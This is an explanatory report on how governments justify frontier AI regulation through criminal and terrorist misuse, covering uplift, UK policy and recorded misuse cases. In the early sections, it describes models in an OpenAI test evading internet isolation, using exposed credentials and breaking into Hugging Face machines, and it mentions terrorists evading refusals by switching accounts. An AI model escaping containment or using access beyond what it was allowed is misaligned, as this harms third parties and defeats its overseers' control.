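# National strategies for regulating frontier AI and the case from criminal and terrorist misuse

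## Frontier AI, misuse and the choices a government faces

Frontier AI regulation consists of the laws, agreements and government programmes that apply to the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most of it dates from 2023 or later, and the United Kingdom, the United States, the European Union, South Korea and China each have their own version. One of the most common reasons governments give for it is that criminals or terrorists could use the models for cyberattacks, fraud, child sexual abuse material or weapons. Another, which calls for different rules and has become far more prominent since the summer of 2026, is that people could lose control of the models.

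### What a frontier model is and who builds one

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. A single general-purpose model can draft a letter, answer a chemistry question and write software, whereas older systems did one job each. The British government used almost this definition in 2023, according to Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* (2023). This threshold rises as models improve, which makes it hard to apply in law, so legal texts use measurable criteria instead. The EU's AI Act uses the number of calculations used in training, and a US order of June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, relies on a classified test of cyber capability.

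Developers build a frontier AI model in stages. In pre-training, they run enormous quantities of text, images and other data through tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. This adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. In post-training, they refine the model for particular uses and train it to refuse harmful requests. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific survey that governments commissioned after a summit in 2023.

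Even that figure understates the spending needed to compete. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with only about a tenth going to the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and basic research. OpenAI's rival Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

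Very few organisations can pay such bills, and most of those that can are in the United States and China. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) counted 59 notable models from the United States in 2025 and 35 from China, with companies producing over 90 per cent of the world total. Notable models are a wider class than frontier models, so the group of frontier developers is smaller still. This concentration makes regulation practicable because a regulator has only a few firms to examine, but it also means that most governments are trying to influence companies based abroad.

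The leaders' advantage is short-lived. By March 2026 the best American model was only 2.7 per cent ahead of its nearest Chinese rival, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index*. Some capable models, many of them Chinese, are also open-weight, so anyone can download the trained weights and run the model on their own machines. Researchers and small firms benefit greatly from this. But developers cannot monitor or recall these models, and users can remove the safeguards meant to prevent harmful use. In October 2026 Epoch AI found the best open-weight model six to seven months behind the closed frontier in cyber capability. On that measure, a restriction that covers only closed models gives a government about half a year before open-weight models catch up.

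### Sources of harm and kinds of attacker

Misuse is harm that a person intentionally causes with an AI model. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, define it by intention and explicitly exclude accidents and incompetent use. An accident is harm that nobody intended, such as when an AI system running a power grid overloads a line because it lacks data showing that the line needs maintenance. Loss of control is harm from an AI system acting in ways its developer or user did not intend and cannot easily stop.

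Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" more narrowly, for scenarios in which people have no clear path to regaining control, and in February 2026 they judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities for it. A case from July fits the broader sense. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models with their safeguards reduced. The models got around the controls that kept them off the internet and found exposed credentials for Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of its machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Avcioglu (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents* that OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July.

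In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) sort risks by which actor, if any, has bad intent, because the countermeasures differ. They also warn that real cases mix the types. For example, a model pursuing its own aims might recruit a criminal to help smuggle out its weights.

Criminals misuse AI for profit or abuse, terrorists for political or ideological violence, and states for strategic advantage. Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, drew most of these distinctions in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), which warned of terrorists spreading fear and destruction, criminals committing fraud and cyberattacks, and, in the "most unlikely but extreme cases", humanity losing control of AI. The distinctions matter because each group responds differently to restrictions and penalties. A criminal weighs effort against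 reward and may give up, or switch tools, if a model becomes harder to use. A terrorist who expects to die has little to fear from prison. A state has trained staff and perhaps its own models, so refusing it an account hardly slows it down. Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight 'huge risks' of frontier AI* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in November 2026 of an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years and named China as probably the best equipped to mount one.

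In every row below, a hypothetical intrusion causes the same damage. It locks a hospital's patient records and forces surgeons to cancel a week of operations.

| What happened | Heading | What might have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| A gang used a model to find a flaw in the hospital's software, then demanded a ransom | Misuse by criminals | Account checks and monitoring by the developer; prosecution |
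| An extremist group did the same in order to cause deaths | Misuse by terrorists | Account checks and monitoring; counter-terrorism policing |
| A foreign intelligence service did it during a diplomatic crisis | Misuse by a state | The hospital's own defences; deterrence |
| A security firm hired to probe the network let an AI agent loose, and it locked the live records in place of a test copy | Accident | Reliability testing; tighter permissions for the agent |
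| A model under test at a developer escaped its test environment and broke in unprompted | Loss of control | Better isolation; duties on the developer before release |

Patients would not know which row they were in, and investigators might not know for some time either. In November 2026 a cyberattack disabled services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. According to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI tools had enabled the attack, but the authorities had not yet determined who was responsible. He used the attack to argue for stronger cyber defences across government, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). That argument holds whoever was responsible, because defences help against any intruder. Using the attack to argue for identity checks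 on users, or for limits on autonomous models, would require knowing which row it belongs in.

### Uplift and marginal risk

A criminal's use of an AI model does not show that the model made a difference. That depends on uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a model than without it. Researchers measure uplift by comparing a group that has a model with a group that does not. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) randomly assigned novices to work with language models or with the internet only. The novices had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five laboratory tasks that together represent a reverse genetics workflow.

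Suppose that 2 in 100 people complete a dangerous task unaided and 5 in 100 complete it with a model. The absolute increase is 3 percentage points, and the relative increase is 150 per cent. Both figures are correct, but they support different policies.

Multiplying the absolute figure by the number of attempts gives the number of extra successes. With 1,000 attempts a year, that is 30 extra successes. With ten attempts a decade, it is 0.3 a decade, or about one every 33 years, which may be tolerable for fraud but not for an epidemic. The absolute figure also draws attention to the 95 people who still fail. Something other than the model is stopping them, perhaps a lack of materials or practical skill, and a government that starts from the absolute figure will want to protect that barrier.

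The relative figure indicates how much the developer's safeguards could prevent. If the model hindered nobody, 60 per cent of the successes would not have happened without it, and perfect safeguards would prevent them. But the ratio does not show how common success is, because a rise from 2 in a million to 5 in a million is also a factor of 2.5. A trial with 100 people in each group would not settle the matter either, because chance could easily produce a gap of 2 against 5.

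Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what search engines, books and existing tools already allow. Those tools include older models, so the baseline shifts as new models are released. Suppose 2 in 100 attempts at misuse succeed without any model, and an open-weight model already in circulation raises that to 4. A new model that raises it to 5 adds three points compared with no model but only one compared with the existing model, so its developer can fairly call the marginal risk small. Bengio and colleagues point out that such increments add up. Three releases that each add one point raise the rate from 2 to 5, even though no single release seems responsible for the increase.

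### Where a government can act

An attacker needs an AI capability and usually some other resource. The attack then does damage, and the authorities respond. Anderljung and Hazell call this sequence the "Misuse Chain". For frontier models, a government can intervene at six main points in the chain.

1. Training. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the data, and a law can impose duties on them once a training run passes a certain size. The EU's AI Act, South Korea's AI law and California's frontier law start here, though their duties continue after release.
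2. Testing. A public body examines a model before customers can use it. The UK's AI Security Institute does this by agreement with companies. Test results settle less than they used to: *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) records that several developers can no longer rule out "high" biological misuse risk on the strength of their own evaluations.
3. Release. The state can ask for a delay, limit the first customers to a trusted group or require registration. The American order of June 2026 works here by consent, and China's registration rules by compulsion.
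4. Access. Developers filter requests, check who their customers are, watch for abuse and close accounts. Legal duties on developers press them to do it properly, and China's content rules bear on the same point.
5. The user's conduct. Criminal law punishes the intrusion or the fraud, whatever tool the offender used.
6. Physical materials. A design for a toxin harms nobody until someone obtains the ingredients. Export controls restrict the precursors of chemical weapons, and companies that make DNA to order can screen what customers request.

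Every restriction on a model also affects honest users. In 2023, an OpenAI image generator refused a request for Joe Biden in a funny hat. Anderljung and Hazell would therefore restrict capabilities only where other measures fall short, the potential harm is high and a targeted restriction is available. This test applies differently to biology and hacking. Unlike a would-be poisoner, a hacker never has to pass the sixth point, so cyber policy relies more on access and on the victim's defences. Open-weight release also removes most of the fourth point.

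The listed measures are less suited to loss of control. The models that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing, so they had no customer account to close, and the threat of prosecution does not deter a model. Rules about release would have applied too late, and the breach happened during the testing itself. That leaves how developers train and contain their systems, which a government worried mainly about criminals has the least reason to examine.

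### Chronology

- 1–2 November 2023: Governments meet at Bletchley Park for the first AI Safety Summit, and Britain launches its AI Safety Institute, as the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* (2023) announced.
- May 2024: A second summit meets in Seoul.
- 1 August 2024: The EU's AI Act enters into force.
- 23 January 2025: President Trump orders officials to end the Biden administration's measures on advanced AI, as described by Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*.
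- February 2025: A third summit meets in Paris, and Britain renames its institute the AI Security Institute.
- July 2025: The White House publishes an AI Action Plan that treats AI as a race with China and calls for fewer rules.
- 2 August 2025: The EU's duties on developers of general-purpose models begin to apply.
- 29 September 2025: California's governor signs the state's frontier AI law.
- 22 January 2026: South Korea's AI Basic Act takes effect.
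- 2 June 2026: Trump signs the order on "covered frontier models", which Klare reads as a turn towards caution.
- 11–13 July 2026: OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face during an internal test.
- 23 July 2026: Members of the US House introduce the FRONTIER Act, a bill on catastrophic risk, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.
- 12 September 2026: Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for slower development, and Trump dismisses such calls two days later, as reported in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).
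- September 2026: Heads of leading American AI companies sign a voluntary accord with Trump, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).
- 28 November 2026: Britain's Department for Work and Pensions discloses the cyberattack on its services.
- 30 November 2026: Burnham calls for an international agreement that humans must keep control of AI.
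- 4 December 2026: AP reports that Democrats, who take control of Congress in 2027, are looking to set guardrails on AI.

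## How governments argue from criminals and terrorists to rules for AI developers

Governments cite the risk that criminals and terrorists will misuse AI as a reason to regulate the companies that develop it, even though those companies intend no harm. Ministers seldom explain how the risk justifies the rules. Britain is a useful case for examining this reasoning because its politicians made the argument early and then revised it in public.

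### Three texts, 2023 to 2025

In a speech on 26 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit, Rishi Sunak warned of terrorists, criminals and loss of control. He argued that the state had to get involved because only the developers were testing the models, they did not always understand what those models might become able to do, and they were competing to build the best ones quickest. He said the country should not leave them "marking their own homework". He announced a testing institute rather than a law, arguing that nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. The institute's brief ranged from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks.

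A week later, 28 countries and the European Union agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which does not mention criminals or terrorists. The signatories wrote of "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control", were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and attributed the risks to capabilities that nobody fully understands. China and the United States both signed, and presumably found it easier to agree on a text that named no culprit. The signatories gave frontier developers a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but set no penalty and left each country to regulate in its own way.

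In February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In his *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he described state-sponsored hackers writing malicious code, fraudsters who stole $25 million with a live deepfake on a video call, people using AI to plan violence, and makers of child sexual abuse images. He did not use the word "terrorist". He said the institute's scientists would study chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and the ways AI could undermine human control, and that losing control of advanced systems "would be catastrophic". He also said they were not looking into freedom of speech or deciding what counts as bias.

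The accompanying press release, the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, listed weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse but not loss of control, so that part of the speech was easy to miss. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, first published hours before the speech, concluded that the institute no longer seemed to be focusing on AI "running amok". The speech contradicts this, as does the letter Kyle (2025) sent ten days later to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, in which he repeated that risks might come "from the models themselves".

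| | Sunak, October 2023 | Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Kyle, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, child abuse, loss of control; also bias and misinformation | Misuse and failures of control, mainly in cyber and biology; also bias and privacy | Weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, child abuse, loss of control |
| Actor | Terrorists and criminals | None named | State-sponsored hackers, criminals, abusers |
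| Cause | Developers test themselves, under competitive pressure | Nobody fully understands the capabilities | Attackers exploit powerful tools with weak safeguards |
| Remedy | State testing by agreement; no rush to legislate | Evaluation, openness, international research | State testing by agreement; a criminal misuse team; a ban on tools optimised for making abuse images |

Sunak attributed the problem to the companies' position. Kyle blamed the attackers and said that US companies had "shown the lead in taking security risks seriously". Both still settled on testing by agreement, so the choice of policy does not seem to depend much on what each saw as the cause.

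### The argument in five premises

Put in order, the full argument runs like this:

1. AI models give malicious actors real uplift.
2. Such actors will use the models to cause harm.
3. The developer is well placed to prevent it.
4. Companies will do too little unless someone makes them do more.
5. The proposed measure reduces the harm at an acceptable cost.

Even if models help attackers and attackers will use them, police, banks and hospitals might be better placed than developers to deal with the problem.

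Sceptics doubt that AI models give criminals and terrorists much uplift, because textbooks and search engines already hold most of the dangerous information and a novice in a laboratory mainly lacks hands-on skill. Others reply that a model can do things a book cannot, such as diagnosing a failed step, answering follow-up questions or writing the code itself.

Controlled trials could settle much of this if they measure the right things. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that developers publish scores for people alone, for the AI alone and for the two together, with confidence intervals. The score for the AI alone is easy to overlook. Suppose novices succeed in 2 attempts out of 100, the model alone in 30, and novices with the model in 20. A trial that compared only novices with and without the model would report an increase of 18 percentage points, but an attacker who let the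 model work alone would gain 28.

Even well-run trials of this kind have limits. According to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), they are slow and expensive, and most will probably rely on college students, who tend to be motivated and used to AI. Models and their interfaces also change quickly, so a result may describe a product no longer in use. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies an improvement that the data may not show. The best evidence against the premise would be a large trial in which a current model, with its refusals switched off, made no difference on a task that matters to an attacker. The refusals would have to be off because a null result might otherwise only show that they worked.

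Perhaps few terrorists would bother to seek AI's help with weapons, since they have mostly relied on ones that are easy to get and hard to bungle, and a commercial chatbot can keep a record of every question. However, the head of MI5, Sir Ken McCallum, said in October 2026 that his officers had caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and attack methods, according to LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail*. He said that AI-assisted biological weapons, the misuse that worried him most, were "not yet realised", but that many terrorists had wanted chemical, biological or radiological weapons for some 25 years and had not found them easy to acquire. If that is right, terrorists have lacked the ability to get these weapons more than the desire, and uplift from AI would increase that ability.

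The relevant evidence is in case files. A chat log on a suspect's phone proves that the suspect used a model, but not that the model provided uplift. To prove uplift, investigators would have to identify the step the model helped with and establish that the suspect could not have managed it otherwise. The absence of attacks is harder to interpret, since it could reflect lack of interest, good safeguards or luck. One remedy is to commit to predictions beforehand. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* makes nine falsifiable predictions.

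Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism legislation, wants companies to design their systems with a teenage neo-Nazi in mind and to hardwire the defences, according to OODA Loop. A practical argument for this is that the developer of a hosted model can see the requests and change the model for every user at once.

The best evidence on the other side came from Kyle, who said that every model the institute had tested was vulnerable to attempts to evade its safeguards. Developers lose control of open-weight models altogether. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, has therefore put much of his emphasis on protecting the targets of attacks. *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that he urged other governments to do the same. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Narayan conceded that openly distributed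 models "make it impossible to be an isolated island".

The developer still matters. A safeguard that experts can defeat may still stop a beginner, and McCallum said he was concerned that "low sophistication actors" would gain. Hardening also suits some targets better than others, since a population cannot be protected against a new pathogen as quickly as a hospital can patch its software. With an open-weight model, the developer's only chance to act is before release. Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, asked developers to allow independent testing at that stage, including for open-weight models, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Could Pose 'Catastrophic Risks' to Global Security, MI6 Chief Warns* (2026). The premise is strongest for hosted models and biology, and weakest for hacking, where attackers can turn to an open-weight model and defenders can take useful steps without the developer.

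Even without regulation, companies have lawsuits, reputations and government contracts to consider, and several have published their own safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one that sets a threshold at "material uplift" beyond other public research or tools, enough for a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon.

That is a serious commitment, but the company decides what counts as material and judges whether its model has crossed the line. This is the problem Sunak raised about companies marking their own homework. There is also a standard economic reason to expect developers to do too little. Most victims of an attack would not be the developer's customers, so the developer would bear only part of the loss, but it would bear the full cost of a delay if a rival released first. Attackers can also choose the least careful developer,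 which limits what the most careful one can achieve.

If this premise is true, it supports compelling companies to cooperate, but the official argument does not reach that conclusion. Sunak said the public should not rely on companies to test themselves, yet he relied on their consent for government testing. A company inclined to do too little could also refuse to cooperate. Kyle avoided this inconsistency by praising the companies, but that left him with less reason to regulate them.

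Sunak's defence was that understanding had to come before law. That was reasonable in 2023 but is weaker after three years of government testing. Ministers have slowly begun to shift. At Labour's conference in autumn 2026, Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", according to Breese (2026) in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. On 12 October he said the government would "legislate wherever necessary".

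Rules meant to stop criminals also restrict honest users, and a criminal may just switch to another model. Opponents of regulation also appeal to security. If leadership in AI is itself a matter of national security, any rule that slows domestic companies looks like a threat to the nation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds this reasoning in what large AI companies told the US government while it prepared its AI Action Plan, and argues that it turns choices with several legitimate answers into yes-or-no questions of survival.

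The answer is to price each measure separately. Testing a few models before release may cost developers some days. Blocking a whole class of biology questions costs researchers something every day. The benefit that has to exceed the cost can be written as a product:

B = N × m × u × s × L

Here N is the number of attempts a year, m the share of attackers whose model falls under the rule, u the increase in success rate that the model gives them, s the fraction of that increase that the rule removes, and L the loss from each successful attack. If there are 1,000 attempts a year, 40 per cent of them use a covered model, the model raises the success rate by 3 percentage points and the rule removes half of that increase, then the rule prevents 6 successful attacks a year. At £100,000 each, the rule is worth at most £600,000 a year.

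In the product, u represents uplift, and N and m represent use. The developer's position and the companies' likely conduct both affect s, which should count only what the rule adds to what companies would have done anyway. Because the terms are multiplied, the rule may achieve little if any one of them is close to zero, even if the others are large.

### Why ministers like this argument

A minister who blames criminals doesn't have to accuse anyone involved in making the policy, whereas complaints about bias tend to implicate an employer, a software company or a government department. The press release on the institute's new name also announced a partnership with Anthropic, so presenting the company as the source of the danger would have been awkward.

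Governments also already have institutions that deal with misuse. Kyle was able to give the institute a criminal misuse team working with the Home Office, and to link it to the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre. In October 2026 McCallum announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre inside MI5, drawing on the police and intelligence bodies that already handle serious crime. Ministers have meanwhile linked ordinary crime more closely to national security. In the UK government's *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026* (2026), the minister compared a cyberattack on Jaguar Land Rover to hundreds of masked criminals smashing up dealerships, and called the cyber security of British business "a matter of national security".

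The third attraction is that a government can act on risk while still claiming to support business and growth. Kyle argued that research into risks helps sales because businesses will adopt only what they trust, and he said his testing was "not a barrier to market access".

There may also have been a diplomatic motive. Days before the speech, Britain and the United States had refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, and Meyer reads the new name as part of an alignment with President Trump. Kyle gave no such reason, but the timing is consistent with that reading. These attractions don't count against the argument, but they do suggest that ministers would have been drawn to it even on middling evidence.

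### Securitisation, and what the new name changed

The political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out a theory of such arguments in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They argue that an issue becomes a security issue when someone with authority presents it as a threat to the survival of something people value, and so wins acceptance for measures that ordinary politics would not allow. Publics, legislatures or other stakeholders must accept the framing and tolerate the response, as *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) puts it. Security in this sense is not an objective condition, but the theory does not imply that the threat is imaginary. It concerns what people allow a government to do once they see an issue as a threat, such as classifying information or restricting who may take part.

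Kyle's speech is the kind that the strict definition of securitisation requires. He chose a security conference and spoke of risks to the people's way of life and to the country's sovereignty and stability. But he did not ask for the exceptional measures that the definition also requires. He took no emergency power, required no company to submit to testing and created no licence. The American order of June 2026, with its classified test, comes closer to meeting the full definition.

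Later scholars broadened the theory to include routine administration, such as which agencies join the work, whom they recruit and what they publish. The new name fits this version better. Kyle brought in the Home Office and defence scientists, and said that the government would share results from testing models of all origins with allies but could not discuss them publicly. Critics who say that the frame favours secrecy can cite this limit on public discussion.

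Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, suggest why alarm about AI produces such different rules. They mapped which words appear close together in EU, US and Chinese policy texts from 2023 to 2025. "Safety" appeared near "health" in the EU texts, "robustness" in the American ones and "stability" in the Chinese ones. They conclude that securitisation, or treating AI as a security threat, puts it on the agenda, and that existing institutions then decide what happens to it. Word counts cannot show what officials were thinking. Britain was not in the sample, but it fits the pattern. It had a testing institute, so its turn to security took the form of more testing.

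Kyle narrowed the institute's remit, even if security always took most of its effort. His written statement *AI Security Institute* (2025) described the new name as a better reflection of priorities the team had "always" had. In an interview that Brooksl reported, he said he wanted to be honest with the public about the work the institute was really doing. But Sunak had included bias in the remit at the outset. Bird & Bird's *Global superpowers sign agreement on AI safety at Bletchley Park* lists techniques for finding bias in training data as an example of the institute's planned work, and Meyer notes that the institute had invited grant applications on societal risks.

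The fact-checking charity Full Fact called the AI Safety Institute's rebrand "disappointing", according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a downgrade of ethics standards* (2025). Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told Meyer that it risked leaving "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed". Rachovitsa (2025), in *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, found that the institute had replaced "societal impacts" in its public material with "societal resilience", and warned that harms will keep looking speculative if nobody researches them. Computer Weekly had reported a similar complaint in 2023, before the rebrand, when experts thought Sunak was too concerned with speculative catastrophes and too little with harms already occurring.

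Kyle answered that his department handled bias elsewhere, through its Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance. This only partly answers the charge of abandonment, because he did not promise those programmes the institute's great asset, its access to companies' models. But the loss may be smaller than the critics feared, since a researcher looking for discrimination in a hiring tool needs access to the tool as employers use it more than to an unreleased frontier model. Rachovitsa also goes too far in saying that the institute now focuses only on security, which she defines as protection against outside threats and malicious actors. Kyle kept human control in the institute's remit, and that falls under neither part of her definition. The OECD's *AI Security Institute* (2026) even describes the change as broadening the mandate.

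One argument for the narrow remit is that it allows more rigorous work. Whether a model can help a novice make a toxin is a factual question, while what counts as a biased answer about immigration is partly a political one. Kyle's statement that the staff are scientists, not politicians, rests on this distinction. The argument is fair for political speech but weaker for discrimination in lending or recruitment, where researchers can count outcomes. A security remit also does not guarantee rigour. Khlaaf (2025), in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, feared superficial scrutiny "under the banner of security" and asked for evaluation insulated from industry partnerships.

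The other claim is that a narrow focus makes the institute more durable, and events so far are consistent with it. The institute has survived a change of governing party and a further change of prime minister. Nation.Cymru's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI* reports that the autumn 2026 Budget added £120 million, and an Associated Press report carried by WFTV puts the institute's annual budget at about eight times that of its American counterpart. Nobody can know how it would have fared if its remit still included bias. The narrow focus also did not satisfy everyone who wanted faster adoption. ITIF's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025) records that the Center for Data Innovation would have preferred an "AI Solutions Institute".

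The part of the remit that the press release omitted has since become the most prominent. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) treats autonomous failures as a risk alongside malicious use, and in it Narayan told companies not to release systems whose risks they cannot adequately control. By 30 November, according to 10 Downing Street, Andy Burnham was putting human control first and "bad actors" in the last of his four guardrails. The criticism about narrowing has continued despite this change. Breese describes British legislators as caught between preventing a future catastrophe and dealing with harms that AI is already causing.

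### Are criminals and terrorists one problem?

The arithmetic below gives a reason to consider crime and terrorism separately, although speeches about misuse tend to group them together. The figures are invented, and each death in the attack is valued at £2 million.

| | Fraud | Attack that kills 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Events a year without AI | 1,000,000 | 0.001 |
| Events a year with AI | 1,200,000 | 0.002 |
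| Loss per event | £1,000 | £200 billion |
| Extra expected loss a year | £200 million | £200 million |

AI adds the same expected loss in both columns, so a government that looked only at the bottom row might apply the same rule to fraud and to the attack. Suppose that rule removes half of the increase. There would be 100,000 fewer fraud cases within a year, and if there were not, officials could change the rule. For the attack, the chance of twenty years with no attack is 98 per cent without AI and 96 per cent with it, and the rule would raise the second figure to 97 per cent. No government could tell from its own experience whether the rule against the attack was working or had ever been needed. It would have to rely on tests of the models, which is the best argument for carrying out those tests before release.

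Filter failures also have different consequences for fraud and for a determined attack. A filter that stops 99 per cent of the extra frauds lets through 2,000, at a cost of £2 million, and banks can refund the victims. A determined attacker needs to get past the filter only once. With a 1 per cent chance each time and a hundred independent tries, the chance of at least one success is 63 per cent. Real tries are not independent, but repeated tries still raise the chance of success. Against such an attacker, the developer has to watch for repeated attempts as well as refuse them, and someone has to guard the materials needed for an attack.

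The fraud estimate is also more reliable, because banks and police count frauds, whereas the one-in-a-thousand figure is a judgement. If that figure is off by up to a factor of ten either way, the extra expected loss could be anywhere from £20 million to £2 billion. A society may reasonably pay more than the expected loss to avoid a disaster it could not recover from, but that does not justify overpaying to prevent fraud.

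Payment checks, refunds and prosecution are therefore better tools against fraud. A rule limited to frontier models would miss most fraud, because a much weaker model can write a convincing fake letter from a bank. For mass-casualty weapons, it makes sense to restrict a narrow set of capabilities before release, even if this inconveniences some biologists. Other offences fit neither category. Ransomware attacks on hospitals are common enough to measure and can also kill. Each child sexual abuse image is itself a harm, which is a reason to ban tools built to make such images.

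A speaker who treats these crimes as one problem can combine evidence of one with the severity of another. Kyle's example of a $25 million deepfake shows that criminals use AI, but it provides little evidence about whether anyone is close to making a pathogen with it. The danger of a pathogen also doesn't justify checking the identity of everyone who wants help with an email.

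## What criminals and terrorists have done with AI, and what tests show

Evidence about AI misuse comes from records of what attackers have done, tests of what models and their users can do, and forecasts of attacks that have not happened. Politicians tend to cite all three together. Records are mainly useful to a government for estimating how many people attempt attacks, and tests are mainly useful for estimating how much a model would help them. Good figures on both exist for hardly any type of harm.

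### Terrorist groups and lone plotters

Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, has produced the most detailed account of terrorists using AI. In summer 2025 and early 2026 she interviewed former members of Boko Haram, the jihadist movement in northeast Nigeria. Juelich (2026) writes in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* that they had started using AI years before. She held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 people, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The interviewees described using ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek for help with explosives, captured weapons, tactics and reviews of past attacks.

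Both of the movement's main factions had organised their use of AI. Between 2023 and 2025, foreign operatives repeatedly trained selected commanders of the faction aligned with Islamic State, and one session drew about 30 to 50 leaders and fighters. Each faction set up a unit that asked the models questions, turned the answers into advice for commanders and managed paid accounts on several platforms. Ordinary fighters generally had no access and sent their questions up the chain of command. When a platform refused a request or blocked an account, trained users asked outside contacts for help or switched accounts. One former fighter said the group had once lost 60 of the 200 men it sent on an attack, and had learnt with AI's help that 20 men were sometimes enough.

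All of this evidence is testimony. A former fighter can reliably report that his unit consulted a chatbot, but he is less able to judge whether the chatbot was the reason for a more powerful bomb or lower losses, since a group at war also learns from experience. Juelich did not measure how much AI had improved the factions' capabilities or check whether the same tactics would defeat current safeguards. She does not claim that AI enabled any attack the factions could not have carried out without it. Still, her findings undermine the common view that jihadists adopt AI slowly and use it mainly for propaganda. They also give developers a reason to test safeguards against a trained team with several accounts, as well as against a lone user.

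Elsewhere the evidence consists mostly of single cases. Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorists' use of the internet, had identified 30 cases of AI assisting terrorist plots by July 2026, with more than 70 deaths in total, according to The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026). At least a dozen of those people died when a car bomb exploded near the Red Fort in Delhi in November 2025, and the other 29 cases average about two deaths each. A member of the group behind the Delhi bombing had researched explosives with ChatGPT and YouTube. It is hard to attribute the bombing to ChatGPT, because the videos alone might have been enough.

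According to NDTV's *How Terrorist Groups Are Using AI To Plan Attacks And Make Bombs*, police arrested a 27-year-old Tunisian in May 2026 over an alleged plot against a museum or a Jewish site in Paris, and investigators said he had used AI in the planning. The case has yet to reach a verdict.

### Fraudsters, abusers and hackers

AI's contribution to some crimes is clear. The thieves who took $25 million with a live deepfake, the case Peter Kyle cited in Munich, needed software that could imitate real people on a video call. AI's contribution to ordinary email scams is harder to judge, because fraudsters sent millions of scam emails before language models existed, and better-written ones may or may not find more victims.

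When offenders use AI to make child sexual abuse images, the model's output is itself illegal. In October 2024 a British court sentenced Hugh Nelson to 18 years in prison for offences that included using AI software to turn photographs of real children into abuse images. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material online, counted 3,440 AI-made abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. Closer searching may explain part of this 260-fold rise, but probably not most of it. Offenders can make such material with image and video generators far less advanced than frontier models, so rules limited to frontier models would affect few of these offenders.

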